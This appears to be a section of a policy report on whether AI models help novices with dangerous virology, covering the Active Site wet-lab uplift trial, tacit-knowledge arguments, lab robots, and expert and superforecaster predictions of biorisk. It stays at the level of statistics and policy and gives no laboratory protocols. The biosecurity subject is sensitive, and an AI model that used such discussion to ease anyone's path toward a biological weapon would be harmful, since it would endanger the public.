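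In SecureBio's reply, Jia and colleagues argue that lack of laboratory experience is a weak defence against misuse. They distinguish muscle memory, knowledge shared within a team, and knowledge that people could write down but often don't. They think these distinctions matter less than how long each skill takes to learn and whether someone needs it to cause harm. They estimate that a novice needs weeks to months to learn to follow a whole procedure or recognise common failures.

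They argue that basic skills are within reach, citing the 131,500 biology degrees awarded in the United States in 2022 and the 7,500 students who enter an annual competition in engineering biological systems. They add that many procedures tolerate a fair amount of error. Donoughe similarly reports that scientists tend to overestimate how hard it is to put their knowledge into writing, but gives no figures.

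Student numbers are weak evidence about someone working alone, because students usually have teachers and equipped laboratories. The control arm's success at cell culture is better evidence that people can sometimes learn basic skills without working beside an expert. The Soviet case doesn't refute this, because it concerned large-scale production at a new site.

The two sides disagree most about how much skill an attacker would need. Jia and colleagues believe that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that building a weapon also involves scaling up, testing and other stages, each of which requires its own expertise. No uplift trial can settle this disagreement, because running the whole process would be unethical. The trials support Jia and colleagues about individual skills but provide little evidence against Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's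 argument about complete programmes.

Part of the claim about tacit knowledge concerns human limits, which should change slowly. People need practice to learn manual skills, beginners misjudge advice, and a large project requires more know-how than one person usually has. The rest concerns the AI systems in the trials, which mostly gave written advice, had access only to what users chose to show them, and couldn't monitor an experiment as it happened. Developers could remove those limits within a few model generations.

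### Video, photographs and robots

Older technology has already made some practical knowledge easier to share. Revill and Jefferson argue that advances in information and communications technology have partly eroded some kinds of tacit knowledge. The Active Site trial fits that view, since both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. A video can show a technique that is hard to describe, but viewers get no feedback on their own mistakes.

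An assistant with a camera might be able to recognise errors in laboratory work. An attempt at Los Alamos went badly, partly because the assistant referred to a red button that didn't exist and partly because participants found the video interface distracting. Both problems concern one early system, so they are poor evidence against later ones. *From Seeing to Acting* (2026), a survey of smart glasses, argues that an assistant must not only recognise an error but also help before it spreads. Whether help arrives in time would be a good test of a laboratory assistant, but no uplift trial published so far has measured it.

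Photographs are a limited substitute because they usually show a mistake only after the person has made it. Active Site found no clear link between image use and success, but it didn't count images sent to Claude, so the share of people who never used images may be lower than the reported 40%.

Robots could make the user's physical skill less important. OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes a test in which GPT-5 proposed changes to a routine cloning procedure and scientists carried them out. In a separate comparison, a robot ran the standard procedure and one of the improved versions. The improvement was 2.1-fold with the robot and 2.4-fold with human scientists, but the robot produced only about a tenth as many bacterial colonies as the scientists did. OpenAI attributed this partly to details of manual technique that the robot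 didn't reproduce. The missing skill therefore affected the yield much more than it affected the comparison between procedures.

A more recent experiment shows how a machine can turn practical skill into a written rule. In *LabApprentice* (Xu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 wrote programs for a robot arm that used ordinary laboratory instruments. A little more liquid landed after the arm stopped pouring, so the model measured the excess and stored a rule to stop 0.8 grams early, which it later changed to 1.2 grams. On a simpler pouring task, the first run took 21 minutes and the third took under 9. A run that started without the stored programs and notes took 23 minutes.

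Xu and colleagues didn't test biology, and a person stood by to refill containers, change cables and deal with anything unexpected. They also point out that small errors add up. If nobody corrects mistakes along the way, a sequence of 20 operations succeeds about 82% of the time when each operation is 99% reliable, and about 36% of the time when each is 95% reliable.

Written advice could still be unable to teach physical skill if robots become reliable enough, but this would matter much less because a novice would need access to a suitable robot instead of that skill. Few novices have that access for now, and the evidence from robots supports only the conclusion that some laboratory skills can be automated.

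### Barriers that trials leave out

Most uplift trials remove several real obstacles before they begin. Active Site, for instance, supplied the laboratory and all the materials. In written exercises, participants may plan how to obtain materials, but they don't have to obtain any. These choices make trials safer and easier to compare, but they also mean that a trial's success rate is the rate among people who already have everything they need.

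Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes how export controls further hinder a covert programme. If it has to buy from several sources, its equipment may not fit together or suit its needs, and it must do more research to make everything work. She also argues that the threat of an inspection or police activity has led programmes to pause work or move equipment. These barriers depend mainly on laws, suppliers and enforcement, so a better model doesn't automatically weaken them, though it could still help someone find suppliers or work around a missing item.

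Leaving out a barrier affects the two usual measures of uplift, the risk ratio and the risk difference, differently. Suppose that among people who have the materials, 10% succeed without a model and 15% succeed with one. If only one person in five can obtain the materials, and access is unrelated to laboratory ability, the overall rates are 2% and 3%. The risk ratio is still 1.5, but the difference falls from 5 percentage points to 1.

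If the model also raises the share of people who can obtain materials from 20% to 30%, the overall rate with the model becomes 4.5% and the ratio rises to 2.25. A trial that supplies the materials would miss that help. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is therefore right that assessments should consider the whole process. Leaving out obstacles overstates how many people would succeed, but it can also understate how much the model helps them.

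### How to cite an old study

Someone summarising the Active Site trial might write, "Research shows that AI does not help novices with dangerous biology." That sentence applies a null result to every model and mistakes it for proof of no effect. It also leaves out who took part and what they did. A more accurate version, using the figures from Hong and colleagues, would be:

From 26 June to 22 August 2025, Active Site tested 153 people with little laboratory experience. Half had only the internet, with AI blocked. The rest could also use that summer's leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. Three core tasks, done with low-risk materials, simulated the production of a virus. Of the people with models, 5.2% completed all three, compared with 6.6% of those without (risk ratio 0.79, 95% interval 0.24 to 2.62). The interval is too wide to tell whether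 the models helped.

The past tense matters because "the models did not significantly increase completion" will still be an accurate account of the trial in 2030, while "models do not increase completion" may already have been false when the paper came out.

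## Can the evidence so far support forecasts?

A developer that waits for a trial to show it needs stronger safeguards will probably have them too late. Righetti, writing for METR, points out that recent filters for dangerous requests probably took teams of engineers months to build. Developers therefore have to guess how much models that don't exist yet will help a novice. The Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed specialists and experienced forecasters on this subject twice. Most respondents in 2025 far underestimated how quickly models would improve at virology questions, while most respondents to the later survey far overestimated how much models would help novices in a laboratory.

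### A virology score that arrived five years early

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong records in forecasting tournaments. The participants estimated the chance that human activity would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, then estimated it again for 13 hypothetical scenarios in which tests in early 2026 had shown that models had a new ability. They also predicted when models would gain each ability.

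The median participant in a forecasting study expected that AI would not match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test until after 2030. The researchers then worked with SecureBio to measure how well teams of virologists do on the test, and found that OpenAI's o3 had already matched the best team by April 2025, more than five years earlier than the median forecast.

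The researchers measured the virologists only after collecting the predictions, so forecasters had to guess how well the virologists would score as well as how quickly models would reach that score. A forecaster who expected a team of virologists to score 80% could have been right about how fast models would improve and still badly wrong about when they would match the team.

The median expert put the yearly risk of such an epidemic at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if models matched the top team on the test. The generalists' median rose less, from 0.38% to 0.7%, according to *AI and Biological Risk*, a forecaster's blog post that draws on the survey. But it rose more than the experts' median, to 3% compared with 2.3%, for a scenario in which models also helped people succeed at practical tasks, including helping one in ten non-experts make a virus.

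Experts also thought that protections could undo most of the added risk. Their median estimate of the risk was 1.25% if models enabled half of non-experts to make a virus. It fell to 0.4% if companies also protected their models against attempts to bypass safeguards and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

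### Too much faith in the novices

During its laboratory trial, Active Site asked the institute to collect predictions of the result. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people: 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Each predicted how many novices would complete all three core tasks.

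| Group | Median forecast, internet only | Median forecast, with models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. Of the three groups, the virologists, who know the work best, expected beginners to have the least difficulty. Parry and colleagues warn that the groups were small. Their strongest comparison, between the virologists' forecast for the model arm and everyone else's, had a p-value of 0.065. But the order of the three groups held in more than three quarters of random resamples of the data. This is modest evidence, from a single trial, that forecasting skill helps more here than knowledge of virology.

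Chance can't explain the largest forecasting errors. In the model arm, 4 of 77 people succeeded, which is compatible with a true rate of about 1% to 13%, so even the superforecasters' forecast of 16% was probably too high. In the control arm, 5 of 76 people succeeded, which is compatible with a true rate of about 2% to 15%, so the overall forecast of 12% was not clearly wrong.

Whether the forecasters were wrong about uplift depends on the measure. Their two medians imply a difference of 15 percentage points, which is outside the trial's 95% interval of about −9 to +6, so they expected far too many extra successes. But the same medians imply a risk ratio of 2.25, which is inside the trial's interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial was too small to show that they were wrong about the ratio. The virologists even did better than the superforecasters on the ratio, since their medians imply 1.3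 and the superforecasters' imply 2.

The result changed the forecasters' views of the danger only slightly. Three months after the survey, 65 of them learned the result and gave a new estimate of the chance of an outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it alone and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A small change is reasonable, because the question also covered laboratory accidents, which have little to do with novices and chatbots. The forecasters also disagreed with each other by much more than the median moved. In the original survey, the middle half of their estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200.

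### Why the two errors do not cancel

Models improved sooner than people expected but helped novices less than expected. These two mistakes may not cancel out, so the overall picture of the danger was not necessarily about right.

That reasoning fails because the mistakes concern different quantities. The 2025 survey asked how fast a test score would rise, and the trial survey asked how much models at roughly that level would help a novice in the lab. Suppose a forecaster predicted that models would reach some score in 2031, and that 20 more novices in every 100 would then succeed. If models instead reach that score in 2026 and provide no uplift, the forecaster was right about uplift in 2026 only by luck, and the forecast for 2031 has no basis. By 2031 models will be far past that score, and nobody knows how much they will help a novice. If help grows steadily with the score, uplift might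 still be modest. If help appears only once the advice is nearly free of serious mistakes, uplift could go from nothing to far more than 20 extra successes per 100 novices in a single model generation.

The mistakes also have different consequences. A developer that underestimates how fast AI is progressing builds its safeguards too late, while one that overestimates uplift may block legitimate biology for no benefit.

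Each error also comes from very few events. The 77 forecasters had much the same public information and were predicting one trial, so their shared error counts as one observation. o3's results compared with virologists were already public when the forecasters were surveyed, and some may have overestimated laboratory uplift because they had just seen experts underestimate the models.

### The standing predictions

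Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters to predict the results of repeating the trial with newer models but the same design, tasks and number of people. Most forecasters lowered their predictions after learning the 2025 result. The median forecast for success with models was then 7% in a 2026 repeat (middle half of forecasts 6% to 7.5%) and 11% in a 2030 repeat (8% to 15%).

A trial of that size could hardly test these predictions. Among 77 people, 7% is between five and six successes, and 11% is between eight and nine. If the true rate were 7%, anything from two to ten successes would be unsurprising, and seven successes would fit the 2026 and 2030 predictions about equally well. Telling 7% from 11% reliably would take about 800 people in each of the two trials. The narrow range of 6% to 7.5% reflects agreement among forecasters who had seen the result and each other's answers, so it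 doesn't show how closely they could predict a new result.

The 2026 prediction may never be tested. Nobody has published a repeat of the study, and one that began its eight weeks of sessions in early December would not finish until 2027.

### Does the reanalysis change the predictions?

The forecasters made these predictions before Rodriguez and colleagues published their reanalysis of the cloning task in November 2026. Its main finding was that bad advice from the models led to many failures. Newer models can correct bad advice much sooner than people can acquire manual skill, so anyone who lowered their prediction because they took the null result as proof of a tacit-knowledge barrier now has a reason to raise it again.

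But the reason supports only a small rise, because virus production would still have limited how many people finished. Even at the reanalysis's most optimistic success rate for cloning, only about 10% of the model arm would have completed all three tasks. That is above the 2026 forecast and close to the 2030 forecast.

Evidence on current models is also mixed. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), a benchmark published in October, found that leading models could handle single cloning operations but didn't yet reliably produce whole plans. It tests one request at a time, without the follow-up questions a person would ask, so it may understate what models can do in a long conversation. It also doesn't measure whether better plans lead to better results in the lab.

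For a repeat with late-2026 models, a forecast of around 10%, with a much wider range than the forecasters' 6% to 7.5%, is easier to defend than 7%. Better cloning advice alone would not justify a forecast of 25%, because that would take 19 successes among 77 people, and only 14 people with models produced the virus in 2025.

### Three ways to make a forecast

| Method | Main assumption | Evidence available | Record so far |
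|---|---|---|---|
| Extend a benchmark trend | Scores keep a stable relation to what people achieve | Many models, but only one large laboratory trial to compare them with | Fairly good for scores a few months ahead; poor for uplift |
| Extend trial results | A repeat differs only in the models, and progress is steady | One large trial and no repeat | None |
| Make the forecast depend on a future result | People will revise their estimates as they said they would | Two conditions that have since been resolved | Nobody can yet check the estimates of risk |

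### Extending a benchmark trend

Benchmarks offer by far the most data. On the Virology Capabilities Test, o3 scored 44% in April 2025 and GPT-5.5 scored 52% a year later. A straight line through those two scores would have predicted about 57% for November 2026. SecureBio measured about 61% for GPT-6.2 Astra, four points above that prediction. Extending a line from o3 through GPT-6.2 Astra gives about 72% for November 2027.

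Forecasters have also done well on benchmarks outside biology. Epoch AI analysed 421 people's predictions for the end of 2025. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. They were almost as close on a test of machine-learning research. They did worst on a cybersecurity test, predicting 62% when models reached 82%, partly because some of them ignored the existing trend. These forecasters could extrapolate from earlier scores, whereas the experts who misjudged the virology test by five years had to estimate the human score themselves. The virology error is therefore weak evidence that people always expect too little progress on benchmarks.

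The rate of improvement can also change. Scores often follow an S-curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again near the ceiling. Some of the 421 forecasters expected scores on a coding benchmark to rise quickly towards the ceiling of roughly 90%, but the scores stopped at 81%, and Epoch AI could not fully explain why. In biology, an average score can flatten while models keep improving at the difficult tasks, and Ellison and colleagues found that recent gains were concentrated in those tasks.

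Predicting a model's score is also much easier than predicting what people will do with the model. In the randomised trial reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), models working alone identified the right condition in 94.9% of cases. Members of the public using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than the control group. Neither standard medical benchmarks nor simulated patients predicted this failure. Similarly, a forecast of 72% on a virology test could be exactly right and still be almost useless for predicting how a novice would perform in a laboratory.

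### Extending trial results

Trials measure the right thing, but identifying a trend requires at least two comparable ones, and Active Site has run only one. The Los Alamos pilot used a different task and had ten participants, so combining it with Active Site's trial doesn't produce a trend.

Repeating the trial once would still leave a wide range of possible forecasts. Suppose that in the summer of 2027, 12 of 77 people with models complete the core tasks, compared with four in 2025. The success rate would have risen by about 10 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 1 to 20 points, or half a point to ten points a year. If progress continued at a rate within that range, the success rate would rise by another 1.5 to 30 points by 2030.

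A straight line is also the wrong shape for this outcome, because a person has to succeed at all three tasks to complete the core sequence. If each task had the same success rate and the results were independent, 40% on each would give 6% overall, 60% would give 22%, and 80% would give 51%. Equal gains on each task would therefore produce larger and larger gains overall. In reality, able people tend to succeed at several tasks, which makes the curve less steep, but it still bends upwards.

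One hard task can also keep the overall completion rate low while models improve at everything else. When a new model helps people past that task, the rate may jump, then stall at the next hard one. Better cloning advice, for example, could produce a jump followed by a stall at virus production. Forecasters who tracked only the completion rate would have no warning of this, whereas results for each task would at least show them which obstacle was next and how many people were stuck there.

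### Making the forecast depend on a result

Forecasters can say what they would conclude if a trial found a given effect, without predicting when models will improve. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to imagine that a repeat trial found 25% success with models and 5% without. Their median estimate of outbreak risk rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, or to 1.3% if half the participants succeeded.

Righetti's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates a steeper relation. In its model, a 10-point rise in novices' success, combined with help in planning an attack, raises the yearly risk from 0.15% to 1.0%. Reviewers gave similar medians but were highly uncertain. The two estimates don't contradict each other, because they cover different events and Righetti's also includes help with planning. But they show how much a forecast depends on which other barriers the forecaster assumes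 will fall at the same time. They are also not fully independent, because Righetti worked on both the trial and the 2025 survey.

This method assumes that people will later believe what they said they would believe, and the early evidence is discouraging. In the 2025 survey, the median expert said that the yearly risk would rise to 1.5% if models matched the top virology team. Models had already reached that level when Parry and colleagues began their survey, yet its median estimate was 0.3%, the same as before. The panels were different, and some developers had since strengthened their safeguards, which experts had said would lower the risk. Forecasters may also have decided that the virology test mattered less than they had thought. Any of these could reasonably explain the lower estimate, but each means that the 1.5% depended on assumptions beyond the test score.

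Experience can't settle which estimates of risk are right. An annual risk of 0.3% gives about a 3% chance of at least one such outbreak in ten years, and an annual risk of 0.7% gives about a 7% chance. Ten years without one would be likely in both cases.

### Predicting when a threshold falls

The date when models will reach a dangerous threshold is harder to forecast than their scores, even when progress is regular. Virology scores have risen by about 11 points a year. If nobody knows whether a model becomes seriously useful to a novice at 70% or at 90%, the date is uncertain by almost two years, even if the trend continues.

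The thresholds that developers use also depend on their own decisions. The 421 forecasters gave a median chance of 30% that OpenAI would raise its chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk level from Medium to High in 2025. It did, and Epoch AI concluded that the forecasters had underestimated how much models could help non-experts. But OpenAI made the change as a precaution, without definitive evidence of such help, and nobody has shown that the forecasters were wrong about uplift itself.

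After the release of GPT-5, *AI and Biological Risk* predicted that models would be able to help novices acquire and use known biological weapons by late 2025, and help experts develop new ones by late 2026. OpenAI had been treating its models as able to help novices in this way since July 2025, but Anthropic didn't say that its own could until September 2026. The predicted date for novices was therefore too late by OpenAI's standard and too early by Anthropic's. In November 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its threshold for new weapons. The expert forecast was based partly on how long a software task AI can complete, which the paper admitted was a very weak proxy for biology.

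A fivefold uplift in a repeated trial would be much easier to recognise than any of these thresholds. A trial with as many people as in 2025 would have about a 95% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 25%, although it couldn't distinguish 7% from 11%. Righetti wants developers to think in advance about which results would require safeguards, and they could specify a fivefold uplift now. Most of the forecasters in the trial survey didn't expect one even in 2030.
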